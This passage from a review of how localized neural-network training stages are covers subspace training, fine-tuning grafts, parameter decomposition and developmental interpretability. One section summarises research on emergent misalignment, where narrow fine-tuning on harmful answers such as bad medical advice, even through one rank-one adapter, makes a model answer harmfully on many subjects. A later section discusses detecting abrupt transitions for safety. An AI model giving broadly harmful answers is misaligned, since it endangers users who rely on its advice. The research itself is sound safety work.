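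But a subspace chosen from a training path already contains information about where training went. In the extreme case, the line between a network's initial and final weights contains the solution, so one direction is enough to describe the outcome. Gradient descent might not reach the solution along that line, and ordinary training almost certainly didn't follow it. The 40 directions are therefore good evidence that a small subspace can be enough, but weak evidence that a network could find one without first training in the full space.

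A small subspace that works also needn't be unique. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by how much training magnifies or shrinks a small change to the starting weights. Training worked almost as well as usual when restricted to about 750 of the most magnified directions. It also worked when restricted to about 1,000 of the directions that shrink, so neither subspace was necessary. In the remaining directions, where training leaves such changes almost unchanged, the network made no progress. The paper calls these remaining directions the "bulk", but Song and colleagues define that term differently and use it for the directions in which learning does happen.

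Most of these experiments measure a classifier's average loss and don't examine a particular developmental stage. They can show that a few directions are enough for training, but not whether each stage uses its own directions.

### Why fine-tuning can be more local

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a narrower task, and it often needs much smaller changes than pretraining does. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a task, then copied the new values of a few weights into the original model, a method called grafting. Copying about 0.01% of the weights recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. When they fine-tuned one model on several tasks, the sets of weights for different tasks hardly overlapped.

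This shows that a very small set of weights can be enough. The researchers found the set by running an optimisation that searched for one, so other sets may also work. Fine-tuning itself changed many other weights.

The clamping experiments suggest why a small change can be enough to fine-tune a model. Most of the parts that had to develop together during pretraining are already in place when fine-tuning starts, as the clamped parts were in those experiments. A new task may only require the model to use an existing feature more strongly or connect it to a different output. Fine-tuning also usually takes fewer and smaller steps, so weights that matter little to the task tend to move less.

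Reinforcement learning shows a different kind of locality. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5 to 30% of the weights had changed appreciably. When they trained only those weights, the model reached the same accuracy and ended up with nearly the same weights as after full training. This is stronger evidence than a graft, because it connects the subset to the solution that ordinary training found.

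However, the changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix. The changes to most matrices were also close to full rank, meaning they involved almost as many directions as the matrix allows. A change can have full rank even if it affects few weights. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, changing only the diagonal affects 0.1% of the weights but can involve all 1,000 directions.

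The count of changed weights also depends on numerical precision. Many language models store their weights in the bfloat16 format, in which a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so a change of 0.00004 would be lost to rounding. Some weights that appear unchanged may therefore have received small updates, which together could still matter in a run with higher precision. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that the updates are sparse mainly because the models train on text close to what they would already produce.

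Rank-one adapters are at the opposite extreme. They change each matrix in only a single direction, but can affect all its weights. The original matrix stays frozen, and the adapter adds a correction baᵀ, where a and b are vectors that training adjusts. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, training adjusts 19,000 numbers instead of 70 million, but the correction can still alter every entry.

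Turner, Soligo and colleagues used such adapters in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. The researchers found that one rank-one adapter was enough to produce it. During training, the adapter's direction turned sharply within a short period, which they linked to an abrupt change in behaviour. The resulting stage is local in weights but broad in data, because a very local change to the model affects its answers to many kinds of question.

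The adapter's form may explain part of the abruptness, since training two vectors that multiply each other can produce a plateau and then a sudden drop in loss, as in the earlier abᵀ example. Emergent misalignment also occurs when fine-tuning can change every weight. The adapter experiment shows that a single direction would be enough to cause it, but not that fine-tuning every weight uses only one.

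### Skills that depend on one another

Changing the training data can reveal dependencies that comparing checkpoints would miss. In their work on narrow AI, Michaud and colleagues used a version of the multitask parity problem in which some skills build on others. The input has 64 bits plus those that indicate the subtask. Each of four basic subtasks is to compute the parity of a different set of four bits. A composite subtask is to compute the parity of all 16 of these bits.

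They trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five subtasks and another 40 on the composite subtask alone. In the first group, 27 networks learned the composite subtask within 2 billion examples, most of them within about 200 million. None in the second group did, although all of their examples were composite, compared with one in five for the first group.

The difference makes sense given the number of possible sets of bits. There are about 500 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only about 640,000 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the four basic parities can combine their results instead of finding all 16 bits at once. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Networks with one hidden layer have no later hidden layer in which to combine those results, but 19 of 40 still learned the composite subtask from the mixture, more slowly.

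When a network learns the composite subtask, the loss on composite examples falls, so this stage is local in data if judged by its effects. But the stage also depends on the basic examples, whose loss fell earlier and may not change during the stage. A method that selects only tokens whose loss improves during a stage would miss the data that made the stage possible. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't know how common such strong dependencies are in real training.

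The same paper's pruning experiments on parity networks, described earlier, showed that skills can be hard to separate in the weights. The researchers also tested this in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, by removing components and retraining the model on Python code. After a moderate amount of retraining, it made little difference whether they had removed the components with the lowest importance scores for Python or random ones. If Python depended on a compact set of neurons, and the scores identified them, random removal should have done more damage.

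The importance scores may be part of the problem, since they correlated only moderately with the effect of removing a neuron. Retraining could also have rebuilt the skill in the remaining neurons. The test also concerns a finished model, and a skill could start in a few neurons and spread later. The list-sorting transformers showed that attention heads can divide up their work long after they learn a task.

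The pruning result is compatible with the grafts that needed only 0.01% of the weights. A graft adds a small change to a complete pretrained model, which still supplies nearly everything the task needs, whereas a pruned model has to perform the whole skill with the weights that remain. A model could therefore acquire the last step of a skill in very few weights while the skill as a whole depends on much of the network.

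Training can also make skills more local. The penalty that separated the two families of parity skills let Michaud and colleagues prune the network much further without losing the family they wanted to keep. The same skill can therefore be spread out in one network and compact in another, depending on the training objective.

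## What each answer would mean for interpretability

Whether stages are local or global affects how much work it would take to follow a network through training and whether anyone would notice a stage.

### Examining only what changed

If stages are local in weights, researchers could understand a model step by step, by working out what the simple early network does and then examining only the parts that change at each later stage.

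Suppose a hypothetical network with 100 attention heads goes through 20 stages during training. If four heads change at each stage, inspecting every change takes 4 × 20 = 80 inspections. If 80 heads change at each stage, it takes 1,600. Inspecting every head of the finished network takes 100, so following the stages saves inspections only if fewer than five heads change per stage. Inspections during training may also be easier, because a researcher can compare each head with its state just before the change and already knows what the rest of the network does.

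This count leaves out interactions between heads. A head can change role when another develops, like the first-layer heads that switched from predicting multigrams to passing information on. After each stage, researchers would also have to check how every changed head works with the others.

| What researchers examine | Heads to inspect | Pairs to check if any two heads can interact | Pairs to check if each head works with five others |
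|---|---|---|---|
| The finished network | 100 | 4,950 | 250 |
| 20 stages, 4 heads changing in each | 80 | 7,800 | at most 400 |
| 20 stages, 80 heads changing in each | 1,600 | 95,200 | at most 5,000 |

If any two attention heads can interact, the stages of training take more checking than the finished network, even if each stage changes only a small part of the weights. Such local changes make the checking manageable only if each head also interacts strongly with just a few others.

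Researchers would also have to find the four heads by measuring all 100 at every stage, which comes to 2,000 measurements. This is worthwhile only if a measurement takes much less work than an inspection. The weight-refined LLC is one candidate measure, although a head's value can rise merely because another head has started to use its output.

If the mixed hypothesis is true, a measure of the whole network would show roughly when to look for changes. But the four heads in a stage might change at different times, so comparing only the checkpoints at the stage boundaries could make 80 separate changes look like 20.

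### Choosing the test data

A stage that is local in data may not be visible in the average loss. If it affects only one token in 100,000, a test set of 1,000 such tokens would show the change clearly, but researchers would first have to think of collecting one.

The choice of data also affects what researchers see inside the network. In the interview with Filan, Hoogland described two induction heads that seemed to do the same thing until the researchers measured their LLCs on computer code. The LLCs then diverged, and further analysis showed that one head specialised in syntax and punctuation.

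Methods that group tokens without labels can find behaviour that nobody was looking for, such as the "fin" of spaces in the small language model. They still need enough examples of that behaviour. The largest analysis of this kind clustered 780,000 tokens, which would include only about eight examples of something that happens once in 100,000 tokens.

Sometimes the training data contain no examples that distinguish two ways of solving a task. *Patterning* trains small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting. Among 30 trained models, accuracy on the missing strings ranged from almost zero to over 90%. Testing the models on more strings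 like those in training could not reveal this difference.

### When most of the network changes

Global stages should be the easiest to detect, since a single number such as the average loss or the LLC may reveal them. They also take the most work to understand. If every head changes at every stage, researchers would have to make 2,000 inspections of the invented network, and each stage would make the previous explanation outdated. This is the "too large" failure that the developmental interpretability programme listed among its risks.

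A stage can be easier to interpret when it is global in behaviour but local in the network. In the emergent misalignment experiments, a single rank-one adapter changed a model's answers on many subjects, so the change was easy to notice and small enough to examine. The worst case is a rare behaviour stored as slight adjustments to weights throughout the network, because few tests would reveal it and no small set of components would explain it.

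Counting the components that change can also overstate how much researchers have to explain. When the deep linear network with 20,000 weights learned a mode, every weight could change, but two patterns and a strength were enough to describe what the network had learned. If real stages are also local in directions but not in components, researchers could still study them one at a time, but they would need to analyze directions instead of the components the architecture provides.

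### Why named components may be the wrong parts

The components of a transformer communicate through a shared internal state with a limited number of dimensions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies how this limits the connections between tokens, features and outputs in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and a 256-dimensional internal state. Multiplying the matrices along each path through the network gives the direct effect of one item on another, called a virtual weight. There are about 331 million virtual weights, so training can't set each one independently. Representing many connections with fewer weights is called weight superposition.

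Suppose each possible next token has its own direction of length 1 in the internal state, and two of these directions have an overlap of 0.3. Moving the state by 1 along the first direction raises that token's score by 1. It also raises the other token's score by 0.3, whether or not this improves the prediction.

Interference weights are virtual weights that are useless or harmful. For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" when completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size was a poor guide to importance. Removing the 70% of virtual weights that had the least effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

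A comparison of two checkpoints could show thousands of connections changing even if only a few of the changes were useful. Removing the interference might still not leave a short explanation, because even after strict filtering, the model had more helpful virtual weights than actual weights.

Parameter decomposition looks for better parts in the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single vector in weight space can represent it. Changing the weights along this vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, and removing the vector should make no difference when it doesn't.

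Their method splits all the weights into a sum of such vectors. It trains the vectors to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to reproduce the network's output with as few of them as possible on each input. In one test, a network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so some neurons had to contribute to more than one function. The method found a vector for each function, including when the neurons were divided between two layers. The separation wasn't perfect, because some vectors also computed part of a second function.

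Each vector is as large as the network, so a decomposition into 1,000 vectors takes as much memory as 1,000 copies of the network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the memory use by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces, which need far fewer numbers than a full matrix. But each piece belongs to one matrix, so researchers have to group pieces to recover anything that spans several layers.

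The method tests which pieces an input needs by removing the others in random combinations and by random amounts. Removing them all at once would be a weaker test. If one piece raises a score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though the network was using both.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. This version searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage, instead of relying on random ones alone. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each position in a text.

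In the second layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every piece that determines where the heads attend spanned more than one head. One head looked like an ordinary previous-token head, but much of the attention to recent tokens, in that head and in others, came from a single pair of pieces. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads that had shown it. If this pair developed as a unit, a study that scored heads separately would have recorded one strong previous-token head and several weaker ones, and missed the pair they shared. The pair was also active on nearly every token, so its formation could be local in directions but global in data.

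The decomposition describes a finished model and doesn't show how the pieces formed. Following them through training would mean matching pieces between checkpoints, which is already difficult for features. The decomposition is also incomplete. Using only the pieces identified as necessary for each input raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Errors of that size could hide many of the later stages.

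A related method might be easier to use during training. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Chrisman et al., 2025) finds directions by reconstructing per-sample gradients instead of weights. Researchers can compute these gradients at any checkpoint, though they would still have to match the directions over time.

### Abrupt change and safety

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks safety is a stronger reason to study transitions than the one Hoogland and colleagues give in their 2023 post. He argues that while a network changes slowly, observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to respond. Extrapolation fails at a transition, so transitions are the most important changes to detect. Hoogland and colleagues' post says that, in the best case, detecting a transition could let researchers stop training or prevent a dangerous capability from forming.

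However, extrapolation fails only for quantities that change abruptly, and observers may be tracking the wrong quantities. If a stage is local in data, the average loss can keep following its trend while one behaviour changes suddenly. Conversely, a sudden change in behaviour can follow a gradual change inside the network. In the modular addition experiment, the circuit formed over thousands of epochs before performance on new pairs jumped. Measurements of the circuit could have given warning of the jump, but Nanda and colleagues designed them after working out how the trained network solved the task.

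A more general measure might give some warning without that knowledge. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the 2023 post, commented that training and test performance lag behind transitions. In the toy model of superposition, the learning coefficient seemed to show earlier that a transition was under way. He didn't know whether this would be early enough to catch a structure as it started to form.

Vanessa Kosoy doubts that transitions should be the central priority. She would put more emphasis on generalisation, how a network behaves on inputs it hasn't seen, because alignment methods must keep working outside training conditions. She adds that a sufficiently universal theory might also help infer human values from human behaviour, which is partly a product of learning.

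The parentheses task supports her emphasis. Knowing exactly when a model settled on a rule wouldn't show whether it had learned to check the nesting or to count parentheses. Researchers could use detected transitions to decide when to examine a model, but they would still need a way to predict what the new solution will do on unfamiliar inputs.

### Steering development through the data

Researchers may be able to influence a stage without fully understanding the structure it produces. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet) tests this on the fin of spaces, a structure that earlier work couldn't trace to any small group of heads. Replacing each run of spaces in the training data with a single space made the fin lose its coherent shape in the retrained model. Adding long runs of closing curly brackets instead produced a similar fin for brackets. Both edits required knowing which data produced the structure,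 but not where it was in the weights.

The paper also proposes a way to calculate such changes from susceptibilities, which measure how a part of the network responds to a small shift in the data. For small shifts,

dμ = χ dh,

where dh is the change in how much each kind of data counts, dμ is the resulting change in a set of measurements of the network, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. Solving the equation in reverse gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a chosen dμ.

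If two heads respond in the same proportion to every kind of data, no reweighting of the data can change one without changing the other. Weak responses are also a problem, because the equation holds only for small shifts in the data. If one structure responds a hundred times less strongly than another, changing it by the same amount requires a shift a hundred times as large.

Wang and Murfet tested the idea on the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight model. They used the second principal component of the susceptibilities to identify tokens in repeated patterns, then multiplied the loss on the strongest examples by 0, 1, 2 or 4 throughout training. They trained four models with each setting.

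Induction heads almost never formed with a weight of 0. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier than usual, and there were often three instead of one or two. The main achievement was identifying the tokens from measurements of the network, since a model would be expected not to learn a pattern that no longer counts towards its loss. Setting the weight to 0 also altered the network's responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and all three altered settings gave a higher loss on ordinary data than the unaltered one.

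This method needs a kind of data that can be changed fairly independently of other kinds, and a structure that responds distinctively to it. The structure needn't be confined to a few components. In this experiment, the target was a pattern across all 16 heads that contrasted the induction circuit with the rest of the model.

The parentheses experiment did not require locality in weights. Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of the whole network, for models that checked the nesting and for models that counted. They looked for examples that affected the two solutions differently, and found that correctly nested strings with two extra closing parentheses added at the end raised the LLC of the nesting solution but hardly changed that of the counting solution. According to internal model selection, adding more of these strings should favour counting, and all 100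 models retrained on the altered data learned to count.

A second set of strings, with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, was supposed to favour nesting by raising the LLC of the counting solution. Average accuracy on the missing strings rose as intended, from 31% to 50%, but not for the predicted reason. The LLC fell for both solutions, and fell further for nesting. The prediction may have failed because the change in the data was too large for the linear equation.

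These methods still take a lot of computation. For the induction experiment, measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall in larger models, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of model size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components at one checkpoint grows in proportion to size.

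Researchers who tried to prevent an unwanted behaviour by changing the training data would also have trouble choosing test data, because they would first have to find examples that the relevant structure responds to. Deleting the obvious examples might not be enough, since the same pattern can appear in many others that look harmless.
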